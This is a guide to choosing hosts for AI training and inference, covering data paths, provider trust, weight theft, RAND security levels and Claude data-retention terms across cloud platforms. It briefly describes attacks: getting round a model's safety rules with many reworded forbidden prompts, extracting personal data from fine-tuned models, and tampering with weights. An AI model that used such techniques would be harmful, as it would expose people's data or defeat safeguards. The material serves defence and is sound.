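# Choosing where AI training and inference run: provider trust, data residency and access to model weights

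## What runs on hired computers, and what can leak from them

Choosing where an AI model runs means choosing whose computers do the work, which country they are in, and which of the host's employees could read the data or copy the model. The choice arises because large models need racks of specialised chips, which most organisations rent or use through a paid service. A hospital that sends patient notes to a chat model puts those records on machines that somebody else controls, and a company that rents computers to serve a model it has built does the same with the model.

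### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers learned from data that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the number of weights in the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single storage drive. Anyone with the weights, a description of the model's architecture (the layout and order of its calculations) and enough chips can run the model without its owner.

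Training produces the weights. The computers pass batches of data through the model, measure how wrong its outputs are, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Long runs break down often. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes sites so large that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and where one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights (usually with the rest of the training state) that a run can restart from. A late checkpoint is very nearly the finished model, and the storage system may hold many of them.

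Inference is running the finished model on a user's input. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens go to an accelerator, a chip such as a graphics processor (GPU) that is built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic. The accelerator processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates the answer one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache. It needs both the model's weights and this cache in its fast memory to produce each new token. The cache is derived from the user's text, so it deserves the same protection.

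### The path of one prompt

Suppose a user types a question into an assistant that runs in a rented data centre.

1. On the user's device the text is readable. The application encrypts it for the journey, normally with TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages.
2. On the public network an eavesdropper sees only the encrypted form.
3. The server that receives the request decrypts it. This server checks who is asking, applies filters and turns the text into tokens, none of which it can do on scrambled text. The prompt is readable here. If the service looks up company documents to add to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, their text joins it before it reaches the model.
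4. The service often writes the request and the response to a log, for security and audit. Encryption may cover the stored log, but any person or program with the key can read it.
5. The receiving server forwards the prompt to the inference server. A careful service encrypts it again for this hop; otherwise it crosses the data centre's internal network in readable form.
6. On the inference server the prompt becomes readable again, and here it meets the weights. They arrive from storage as an encrypted file (if the model owner has taken that precaution), and the server decrypts them and loads them into the accelerators.
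7. In the accelerator's memory the prompt, the cache, the weights and the emerging answer are all unencrypted. The prompt stays for seconds or minutes, the weights for as long as the model remains in service.
8. The answer goes back by the same route, readable on the inference server and the receiving server, encrypted again on its way to the device.

In a system that encrypts everything it can, user text is readable in only two places, the receiving server and the inference server, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025). The weights need to be readable only on the inference server. This is a research design and close to the minimum, so an ordinary service probably has more places where data is readable, starting with the log. Data can also remain in an accelerator's memory after a job ends. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the operator does not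 clear that memory properly, the next customer on the same chip may be able to read the previous customer's data.

Some people can reach the data from outside this path. The provider runs a control plane, the administrative systems its staff use to start, copy, reconfigure and shut down machines. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine and change its firmware regardless of what the main operating system is doing. An attacker who takes over either one can bypass protections that look complete from inside the customer's software.

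### Three parties and what each wants hidden

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe inference as a computation among three parties. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner, the person or organisation whose text the model processes, wants the same for the inputs and outputs. The provider, which operates the computers, has no secrets of its own to protect, but it wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot read theirs, because that assurance is worth money and spares it blame.

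Guo and Tomlinson call the same three-way relationship a "Trust Dilemma" and add that the provider has its own worry, because the code customers bring may be hostile. Such code also puts everyone else on the site at risk, since a program that breaks out of its virtual machine may reach another customer's memory. The provider therefore has good reasons to inspect what runs on its machines, but the other two parties have good reasons to prevent that, and no contract fully removes the conflict.

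One organisation can fill two of the roles. A developer that serves its model from its own data centre is both model owner and provider, so its customers have one fewer party to trust but depend more on that developer. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own records may count as the owner of the adapted weights, which can carry traces of those records. If a model's original weights are already public, nobody needs to keep them secret, but a company that runs the model still needs to know that its copy is the one it chose.

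### Why encryption does not cover the computing

Providers commonly advertise encryption "at rest" and "in transit", which protect data if someone steals a drive or taps a cable, respectively. Neither applies in step 7. Inference is largely matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Ordinary encryption scrambles both the prompt numbers and the weights, so multiplying them in encrypted form gives nothing useful. The machine must therefore hold the key or receive decrypted data from something that does, and anyone with enough control over the machine can in principle read the decrypted data.

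There are two ways around this. One is hardware that isolates and encrypts the working memory so that the machine's operator cannot look inside, known as confidential computing. The other is mathematical. Fully homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If Enc(a) stands for the encrypted form of a number a, and Dec for decryption, the scheme supplies two special operations for which

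Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) ≈ a + b and Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) ≈ a × b.

The user encrypts the prompt and holds the only key. The server runs the model on the encrypted prompt and returns an encrypted result. The approximation signs are there because CKKS, the variant that researchers use for language models, works with approximate decimals.

Running a language model takes more than addition and multiplication, though. Steps such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, use exponentials and division, which engineers must replace with polynomials that are close enough over the expected range of inputs. The server can also do only a limited number of multiplications before it has to run a compute-intensive refresh, called bootstrapping.

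Inference on encrypted data is still very slow. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per output token on a GPU for Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes more than eight hours. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds to run a 128-token input through all 32 layers of the same model on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. That is 4.5 times as fast as an earlier packing method on the same hardware, but a chat service that produces ten tokens a second would still need roughly a thousandfold improvement on the *Cachemir* figure, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. In mid-2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for inference at the scale and speed that services require, and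 the 2026 results don't overturn that. At most, they might make it usable for someone who needs only a very short output from each of a few hundred short, highly sensitive records a day and can wait six minutes for each.

Besides being slow, both systems leave the weights unencrypted on the server, so they don't protect a model owner who distrusts the provider. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees, so their guarantee doesn't cover a server that secretly runs a different model. Secure multi-party computation, an older family of methods, splits the work among several machines so that no single one sees the whole input. It has handled fairly large models, but it requires either heavy traffic between the machines during inference or a third party that everyone trusts not to collude.

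### Four harms

A poor hosting choice can cause four different kinds of damage, and a measure that prevents one may do nothing about the next.

The most familiar kind of leak is exposed data, when someone who shouldn't see prompts, answers, attached documents or training data reads them. This can happen anywhere on the path where the data is readable. Logs are an obvious target because they gather many users' text in one place. The data's owner and the people it describes suffer most of the harm.

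Someone who steals a model's weights gets much of what the owner spent years and possibly billions of dollars to build, as Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of *Financial Times* reporting, explains. The owner cannot get the copy back, and the thief can run the model without the safety restrictions that the owner applies to public use. The theft of a highly capable model is therefore a public danger as well as a commercial loss.

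Only a few cases of weight theft have become public, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, since a competent thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported far more instances of distillation, in which a rival puts many questions to a model and trains its own system on the answers. A distiller uses the service like any other customer, so moving the model to a different host does little to stop it. US senators have also raised the risk of weight theft by a host's own employees. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes a letter to Amazon's chief executive about vetting, insider threats and how many Chinese nationals on its staff have privileged access to weights.

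Altering weights gets less attention than stealing them. An intruder or insider who can write to the stored file or the accelerator's memory can change how the model behaves. Guo and Tomlinson point to research on Rowhammer-style attacks, which flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells and can substantially reduce a model's accuracy when aimed at a GPU. An attacker can also change the model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. Some failures are accidental, as when a defective chip returns wrong results without raising an error or a team deploys an unapproved version. A damaged model may still give fluent answers, so the customer needs a way to check that the weights in use are the intended ones, which secrecy measures alone don't provide.

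Customers can lose service without any leak. Attackers can flood a model with requests that demand heavy computation, or go after the site's power and cooling. The provider can suspend an account, and a government can order it to. Such government orders are now a political issue in the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that customers may keep American models out of critical workflows if they cannot predict whether officials will restrict or suspend access without notice and on unpublished grounds. The letter argues for a policy, and this warning concerns what customers may do, not what they have done. Still, if an organisation depends on a hosted model, strong encryption and loyal staff at the provider will not keep the service running when someone with authority switches it off.

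Protecting against one of these harms can increase the risk of another. Spare copies of the weights at a second site protect against lost service, but they also give a thief another place to steal the weights from. Detailed logs help catch intruders but contain sensitive text that could itself leak.

### Location, and the order of the decision

Data residency is a commitment that the provider stores data in a named country or region. A provider can keep this commitment and still send a record stored in Germany to an accelerator on another continent for the few seconds that the model needs it. Inference residency is a commitment that the model's computation on the data also happens in the named country or region. Data sovereignty concerns which states can compel access to the data, wherever it is.

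An organisation can avoid a good deal of wasted work by settling these matters in order. Sensitivity comes first, because a customer-service script and an unreleased model face different attackers and justify different levels of spending. The hosting arrangement comes second, because it determines which party holds the readable text and the readable weights. Location comes third and narrows the list of providers, and the organisation then chooses among those that remain. It can ask which of a provider's staff could reach the machines only once it has a particular provider in mind. Protections come last, because each has to close a specific gap left by the earlier choices. If no affordable protection closes a gap, the organisation has to change the arrangement or keep that workload off hired computers.

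## Sorting workloads by sensitivity and likely attacker

The first step is to list the workloads and grade each one. A workload is one model doing one job on one kind of data, so a company that uses the same model to draft adverts and to summarise medical records has two. Each workload needs separate grades for its data, its weights and how long the organisation can manage without it, because a combined grade hides differences that decide where the work can run. For example, a freely downloadable model that reads patient notes handles legally protected data, but its weights don't need to be kept secret. When a developer tests an unreleased model on published exam questions, only the weights need protecting.

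### Classes for data, weights and service

Five classes cover most data:

- **Public:** anyone can already get it, as with a published manual.
- **Internal:** routine business documents whose exposure would be awkward but survivable.
- **Personal:** anything that identifies or describes a person.
- **Legally regulated:** data that carries specific legal duties, such as health or payment records. Many countries regulate all personal data to some degree, so this class is for data with stricter rules on top.
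- **Secret:** information whose exposure would do lasting damage, such as an unannounced merger or a defence design.

The class applies to everything that enters or leaves the model, including whatever users type into it.

Weights need to be sorted into four classes: openly published, fine-tuned, proprietary, and proprietary with dangerous capabilities. Fine-tuned weights come from training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, which may be private. Proprietary weights are those the owner keeps to itself for commercial reasons. Dangerous capabilities include serious help with a large cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers whose policies set thresholds for such capabilities and call for weight security. A model that belongs to two classes needs the protections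 of both.

A developer should also grade each version of a model separately. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, points out that leading AI companies keep internal versions with the safety restrictions removed, as well as models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief could do more harm with these than with the version that customers use.

For service, it is enough to record whether the organisation could cope without the workload for days, for hours or only for minutes.

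### Fine-tuned weights can reveal their training data

Training makes a model more likely to produce the text in its training set. If a phone number follows the same words in several records, the model may supply the number when somebody types those words. To try this, an attacker needs only permission to use the model, not its weights.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how the risk grows with repetition. They planted email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 other fine-tuning examples, repeated each entry between 1 and 50 times, and prompted the finished model with the words just before the entry. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, the attack recovered 46.9% of the entries that appeared five times and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. On Gemma-3-1B, it recovered almost nothing at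 ten repetitions but 61.7% at fifty. In case some entries were easier to memorise than others, they also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 entries at every frequency. The attack recovered none of these after one appearance and 90% after ten.

These figures probably overstate the risk for many ordinary uses, because part of the fine-tuning taught the models to pick out and repeat personal details. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested a case less favourable to the attacker. They fine-tuned models on German hospital discharge summaries in which names appeared in the inputs but never in the answers the model had to produce. Given the preceding text and the first letter of each name, Llama-3.2-1B completed 91 names correctly, up from 25 before fine-tuning, though both totals included only 15 distinct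 names. How often a name appeared in the data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often it was reproduced, so removing duplicates would be an unreliable defence for records like these.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), by contrast, reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, are highly resistant to extraction. Yet both experiments above recovered data from models trained with LoRA or a close variant. The difference may be due to the attack, because *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* follows earlier work in starting the model from an almost empty prompt, whereas the other two teams supplied the exact words before the secret. Someone with a redacted copy of the records could do the same.

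The best-tested defence is differentially private training, which limits how far any one record can move the weights and adds random noise. Formally, a training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean that one record has less effect on the outcome. With ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts. The formula does not guarantee this result, because its bound covers single records and offers practically no protection for a number that appears in fifty of them. The privacy protection also reduced accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B and from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama-3.2-1B.

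Fine-tuning can also cause a model to output data from its earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. A hospital that gives its adapted model to a partner for further training therefore can't assume its records are safe just because the model hasn't output any so far.

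The prudent rule is to classify fine-tuned weights at the level of the most sensitive data in their training set, and to let only people who are allowed to see that data query the model. An organisation can relax this rule after a direct attempt to extract the data fails. Statistical scores are a weaker check, because in tests by Noor and colleagues they were poor predictors of which entries would be extracted.

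### Published weights still need protection against alteration

The US research organisation RAND notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that keeping a model's weights secret is pointless once they are public. The remaining danger is that someone alters them. The NTIA, a US government agency, observes that open weights let an organisation run a model without sharing data with its developer, which matters in health care and finance. A tampered model could do serious harm in those fields, for example by leaving a drug allergy out of a patient's summary.

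Tampering doesn't require a sophisticated attacker. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the ideas behind AI systems, experts rated attacks through software suppliers, including the poisoning of open-source machine-learning components, as highly feasible for attackers at every level. Anthropic's legislative proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), counts both theft and malicious modification of a covered model's weights as critical safety incidents.

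Basic protection against tampering takes little effort. A publisher can list a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file that changes if even one weight changes. The organisation computes the hash when it downloads the file and again whenever it loads the model, and it allows very few people to overwrite the stored copy. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the original was sound or that the weights in memory have stayed unaltered since loading.

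### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines security levels SL1 to SL5, each of which should probably stop the attacker class with the same number. The levels are cumulative and cover only the theft of weights.

| Level | Attacker it must withstand | Measures that mark the step up |
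|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of who accesses sensitive files |
| SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; keys in a managed system; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; two independent layers of security |
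| SL4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

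The largest practical change for most companies comes at SL3, the first level that takes insiders into account. At SL4, the expected attackers change from criminals to intelligence agencies. According to RAND, the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 scale, but only a handful at OC5. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with what was then available.

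Choosing an attacker class requires estimating who would pay for an operation to get the asset and how many would try. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, 20 attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. A company with nothing that interests a state can still attract many cheap attacks, so SL1 is a poor choice for anything on the internet.

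### The levels that developers have reached

No public audit rates developers on this scale, so the figures are estimates. In the talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), the co-leader of a cross-industry task force on SL5 guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at broadly SL3. It credited Anthropic with some steps towards SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave, although that limit is enforced at network level and SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

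Anthropic's statements are compatible with that estimate. When it introduced its ASL-3 standard in 2025, Anthropic said the measures protected weights against non-state attackers. The February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists Anthropic's plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary, notes that those recommendations name SL4. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sensibly leaves out details that might help attackers, so outsiders can't verify much of this and customers have to take the security level largely on trust.

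An SL3 rating also does not rule out ordinary mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, on the day of its limited release. The group reportedly used the model but did not take its weights.

Observers disagree about whether SL3 is enough. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* considered it appropriate for the models of its day because criminals might steal weights and publish them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for at least protection against OC4 attackers for internal models that are riskier than the public ones. The second position is stronger for those models, because intelligence agencies are likely to try to steal a model whose abilities matter to national security, and SL3 does not aim to stop them.

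### Minimum protection for each class

RAND wrote its security levels for developers of leading models, so applying them elsewhere takes judgement. The pairings below are a reasonable starting point. Each assumes an attacker who would plausibly target the asset. A workload must satisfy every row that applies to it.

| Class | Minimum protection | Arrangements ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Control over who can change it | None on grounds of secrecy |
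| Internal data | Business account, encrypted storage, multifactor login | Staff's personal accounts; services that train on customers' prompts |
| Personal data | The same, plus short log retention and a contract on data handling | Services that won't state how long they keep prompts or who can read them |
| Legally regulated data | The same, plus the location, contract terms and access records that the law demands | Any host that won't commit to those terms in writing |
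| Secret data | The organisation's own machines, or hardware that keeps the host's staff out | Any service whose staff can read prompts |
| Openly published weights | Fingerprint checks; very few people able to overwrite the file | Copies from unverified sources |
| Weights fine-tuned on private data | The protection due to that data; an extraction test before wider use | Publication; access for users who may not see the data |
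| Proprietary weights | SL2, or SL3 if theft would threaten the business | Copies on laptops; hosts that keep no access log |
| Proprietary weights with dangerous capabilities | SL3 at once, with a funded plan for SL4 | Hosts where one employee acting alone could copy the weights |
| Service needed within minutes | A tested fallback that does not depend on the main host | A single provider |

### Five workloads at one company

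Suppose a company sells software that helps hospitals to read X-rays. It has five uses for AI.

1. **A website assistant that answers questions from published manuals.** The manuals are public, but visitors will type in their names and sometimes their symptoms. The data class is therefore at least personal, and the company should warn users against entering medical details. The weights belong to an outside developer, and the company could do without the assistant for days.
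2. **A coding assistant for its engineers.** Most of the source code is internal. The code for an unannounced product is secret, so the company either keeps that part away from the assistant or runs a second assistant on its own machines.
3. **A summariser for hospital reports, built on an unmodified open model.** The data is legally regulated. The weights need fingerprint checks but no secrecy. Doctors use the summaries during consultations and can wait only minutes, so this workload needs a fallback.
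4. **The same open model, fine-tuned on past reports to draft new ones.** The file is almost identical to the one in the summariser, but it now takes the class of the patient records. A clinic's phone number may appear in thousands of them, which is harmless, and a frequent patient's name may appear in dozens, which is not. The company shouldn't offer the model to a second hospital before it has tried to extract such details.
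5. **Training its own image-reading model.** The weights are proprietary and worth most of the company's value, which justifies SL3, and every checkpoint needs the same protection as the final version. The scans are legally regulated. Training can stop for a day and restart, so the company has no need to pay for a spare site.

None of the five workloads falls into the dangerous class, and few organisations outside the leading developers will have one that does. Only the drafting and training workloads raise hard questions about who could copy the weights, so the others are easy to place.

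### How far to trust the levels

The security levels rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked how feasible each would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted the levels after further consultation. RAND found real cases of the vast majority of the 38 attacks. It did not compare break-in rates at organisations on different levels, so nobody can say how much less likely theft becomes when a company moves from SL2 to SL3.

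The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued about whether the number of people with access to weights must fall to the low tens.

The attacker descriptions may also be going out of date. RAND defined them in 2024 by human labour and budgets, and AI now does some of that labour. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. If that figure is roughly right, an attacker with a $10,000 budget can attempt attacks that once took a larger team, and an organisation near the boundary between two levels should choose the higher one.

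Choosing a higher level everywhere would be a mistake, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints on daily work to become noticeable at the third level and to reshape the organisation at the fourth and fifth. They are writing about protecting ideas, which restricts researchers more than guarding a file does. But Thiergart also warns that the strict separation of information usual in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. An overcautious grade can also lead staff to work around the rules. If the X-ray company treats every document as secret, its staff will have no approved assistant for routine letters, and some will probably paste those letters into personal accounts.

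Waiting for measured break-in rates wouldn't produce a better scale soon. Security officials told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a scale based only on public cases would understate the threat. Experts agree most about SL1 and SL2, where most organisations still have work to do. A company that finds weights on a laptop has a security gap to close, whatever experts decide about SL5. The levels also discourage lopsided spending, since excellent network security doesn't stop a bribed employee or protect a forgotten spare copy.

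## Hosting arrangements and who can read what in each

Once an organisation has graded its workloads, it can match each one to a hosting arrangement. Seven arrangements are common, ranging from sending prompts to the model's developer over the internet to running a model on a site with no outside connection. They differ mainly in who operates the machines, and the operator can usually read whatever the machines process.

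Being able to read a prompt is different from being allowed to. An engineer at a cloud company may be able to inspect a server's memory but have no contractual right to do so. A safety reviewer may have the right to read a prompt that software has flagged as suspicious, but only from a stored copy. Zero data retention removes most stored copies, which limits what the reviewer can read but doesn't affect the engineer's ability to inspect memory.

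### Seven arrangements compared

Large cloud companies offer several of the seven arrangements. Their model services let customers call ready-made models and pay by usage. Examples are Amazon Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud's Agent Platform, and Microsoft Foundry on the Azure cloud. The same companies rent out virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server that behave like separate computers. Specialist GPU companies rent whole machines to customers that install their own models. Government clouds serve public bodies from separate facilities, and sovereign clouds aim to keep data and operations under the control of one country or region.

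The table assumes ordinary machines without confidential computing. The contract column gives typical terms, which a particular contract may change.

| Arrangement | Who operates the hardware | Who holds the weights | Who can technically read prompts | Who may read them by contract | Models available | Work left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | The developer, or a cloud company it rents from | The developer | Staff of the developer and of any cloud company beneath it | The developer's reviewers, for flagged content | That developer's full range | Accounts, access keys, rules on what users send |
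| Cloud company's model service | The cloud company | The service's operator, which may be the cloud company or the developer | Staff of the operator and of the cloud company | Whichever company reviews abuse for that model | Many developers' models, sometimes later or with fewer features | The same, plus retention and access settings |
| Rented virtual machine | The cloud company | The customer | The cloud company's privileged staff; the customer's administrators | The customer; cloud staff for support or legal demands | Open models and the customer's own | Operating system, model software, updates, logs |
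| Whole machine from a GPU company | The GPU company, perhaps in another firm's building | The customer | The GPU company's privileged staff; anyone who can tamper with the machine | The customer; others as the contract allows | Open models and the customer's own | The same, often plus drivers, storage and internal networking |
| Government or sovereign cloud | A separate part of a cloud company, or a local operator | As in the equivalent ordinary service | That operator's privileged staff | As in the ordinary service, within stricter official rules | Usually a shorter list | Proof of eligibility, plus the work of the equivalent service |
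| Owned machines in a shared or private building | The customer; a landlord may run power and doors | The customer | The customer's administrators; anyone who can tamper with the machine | The customer and any repair firm it admits | Open models, its own, and any that a developer will license | Everything, including repairs and disposal of drives |
| Site with no outside network | The customer | The customer | Administrators and others with access on site | The customer | The same | Everything, plus carrying updates in by hand |

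Renting a whole machine keeps out other customers, which removes the danger of one breaking out of its virtual machine, but it does not keep out the machine's owner. The GPU company still controls the baseboard management controller, and its technicians can reach the drives. Without confidential computing, the company that supplies the computers "can read anything in host memory", according to *Security Model*, documentation from Cohere, a language-model developer that sells an encrypted alternative. The same applies to virtual machines.

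A government or sovereign cloud changes who has privileged access, and often which laws bind them, but it doesn't by itself prevent that access. These clouds can also offer fewer models, and the selection varies between them. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 for AWS GovCloud, its US government service, but not for its European Sovereign Cloud region in Germany, where Amazon's own Nova Pro and Nova Lite are available. A European ministry that requires the sovereign region may therefore have to use a different model from the one it tested.

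Cutting off the outside network stops remote intruders and prevents the machine from sending data to a supplier, but the site's administrators can still copy files onto a drive. Staff must also bring in each software update and new model on physical media, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer and the media can carry malicious code.

The same table matters to a model owner, who has to worry about who could copy its weights. If the owner rents virtual or whole machines, the host's privileged staff may be able to copy them. Letting a cloud company operate the model carries the same risk, even though it can reduce the number of parties the data owner has to trust. For example, when AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't see the prompts, but Claude's weights are on machines that AWS controls.

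### Claude on six platforms

The company that bills a customer for an AI model may not be the one that handles the customer's prompts. For example, businesses can call Claude models through six platforms. Anthropic operates four of them: its own Claude API (the interface through which software calls the model), Claude Platform on AWS, an Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud, and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. AWS operates Bedrock, and Google operates a second service on Google Cloud. Each platform's operator is also its data processor, the legal term for a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

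Retention depends on the model as well as the platform. Anthropic applies special rules to its Fable and Mythos models, which it calls Covered Models because their abilities could do more harm if misused. Fable is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos.

| Platform | Operator | Most Claude models | Fable models | Who may review flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Anthropic | Zero retention on request | 30 days, held by Anthropic | Anthropic |
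| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Zero retention on request | 30 days, held by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Zero retention on request | 30 days, held by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Zero retention possible for each Azure subscription | 30 days; not available on the Azure-hosted option | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No storage of prompts, for example with Opus 4.8 | Up to 30 days, held by AWS | AWS |
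| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Prompt logging off by default | Up to 30 days, held by Google | Google, under its abuse-monitoring rules |

Anthropic says it does not keep conversation content by default on its own platforms, yet its settings list 30-day retention as "standard" and customers must ask for zero data retention. An organisation should assume its prompts are stored until it has confirmed a zero-retention arrangement in writing. The arrangement doesn't carry over to new organisation accounts, so each one needs a separate request.

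Some features store data even under a zero-retention arrangement. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which are large sets of prompts submitted together, for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and the containers in which Claude runs code for up to 30 days. The interface does not block these features for zero-retention customers, so an engineer who adds file uploads to a product may start storing sensitive documents without seeing an error. Anthropic blocks most ineligible features on accounts it has set up for US health data, but a company on zero retention has to use its own code to block features that store data.

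### Buying through a cloud company

Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock are easy to confuse because both appear on an AWS bill. When Claude Platform on AWS launched, Anthropic processed its data outside AWS, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic now uses AWS infrastructure to process requests and store prompts for workspaces created since 18 September 2026, according to its *Claude Platform on AWS*, but older workspaces may still send data elsewhere. Anthropic is still in charge of the prompts that run on AWS machines. It directs customers to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only data processor or need certain US government approvals.

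Microsoft Foundry similarly lets customers choose between Claude "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic", and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as services that Anthropic operates. With the Azure-hosted option, inference runs on Azure and any retained content stays there, including flagged content that Anthropic may review, but safety scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. The Azure-hosted option is the default when a model supports both. Fable is available only on Anthropic's machines, so switching to that stronger model moves a customer's prompts out of Azure.

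Some customers have objected to this division of roles. InfoQ (2026), a software-engineering news site, quoted a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry. One anonymous account is weak evidence of how banks generally behave, but the concern is still reasonable, because hosting on Azure does not make Microsoft the company that handles the prompts. Foundry also had no European processing zone for Claude at the time, which is a separate issue.

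Both services on Google Cloud run inference on Google's machines, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, and the customer chooses which company manages the service. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* shows that the Google-managed service lacks some features, including code execution and batch processing. Several of the missing features store data, so a customer who is cautious about data storage may lose little.

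### Who reviews suspected abuse

Providers keep prompts partly because some misuse can't be detected from a single request. One way to get round a model's safety rules is to send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question until one works. Each version looks like an isolated oddity, so software can spot the pattern only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this reason for storing Fable and Mythos prompts.

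Automated systems scan the stored text and flag some of it, and a person may then read the flagged part. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read retained conversations, that only a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and that it logs each access in a record the reviewers cannot alter. These controls are sensible, but this is Anthropic's own description of its practice. Anthropic normally deletes the data after 30 days, but it may keep the prompts and answers from a session its systems flag for up to two years, even for a customer with zero data retention.

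On Bedrock, AWS's reviewers replace Anthropic's. Under AWS's *Data retention*, a customer must switch on a mode called aws_review before using Fable 5 or 5.1, and AWS may review any request to these models but does not share the text with Anthropic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes human review more narrowly, as covering only traffic that a classifier has flagged. A customer with strict obligations should ask AWS to confirm that its staff review only flagged traffic.

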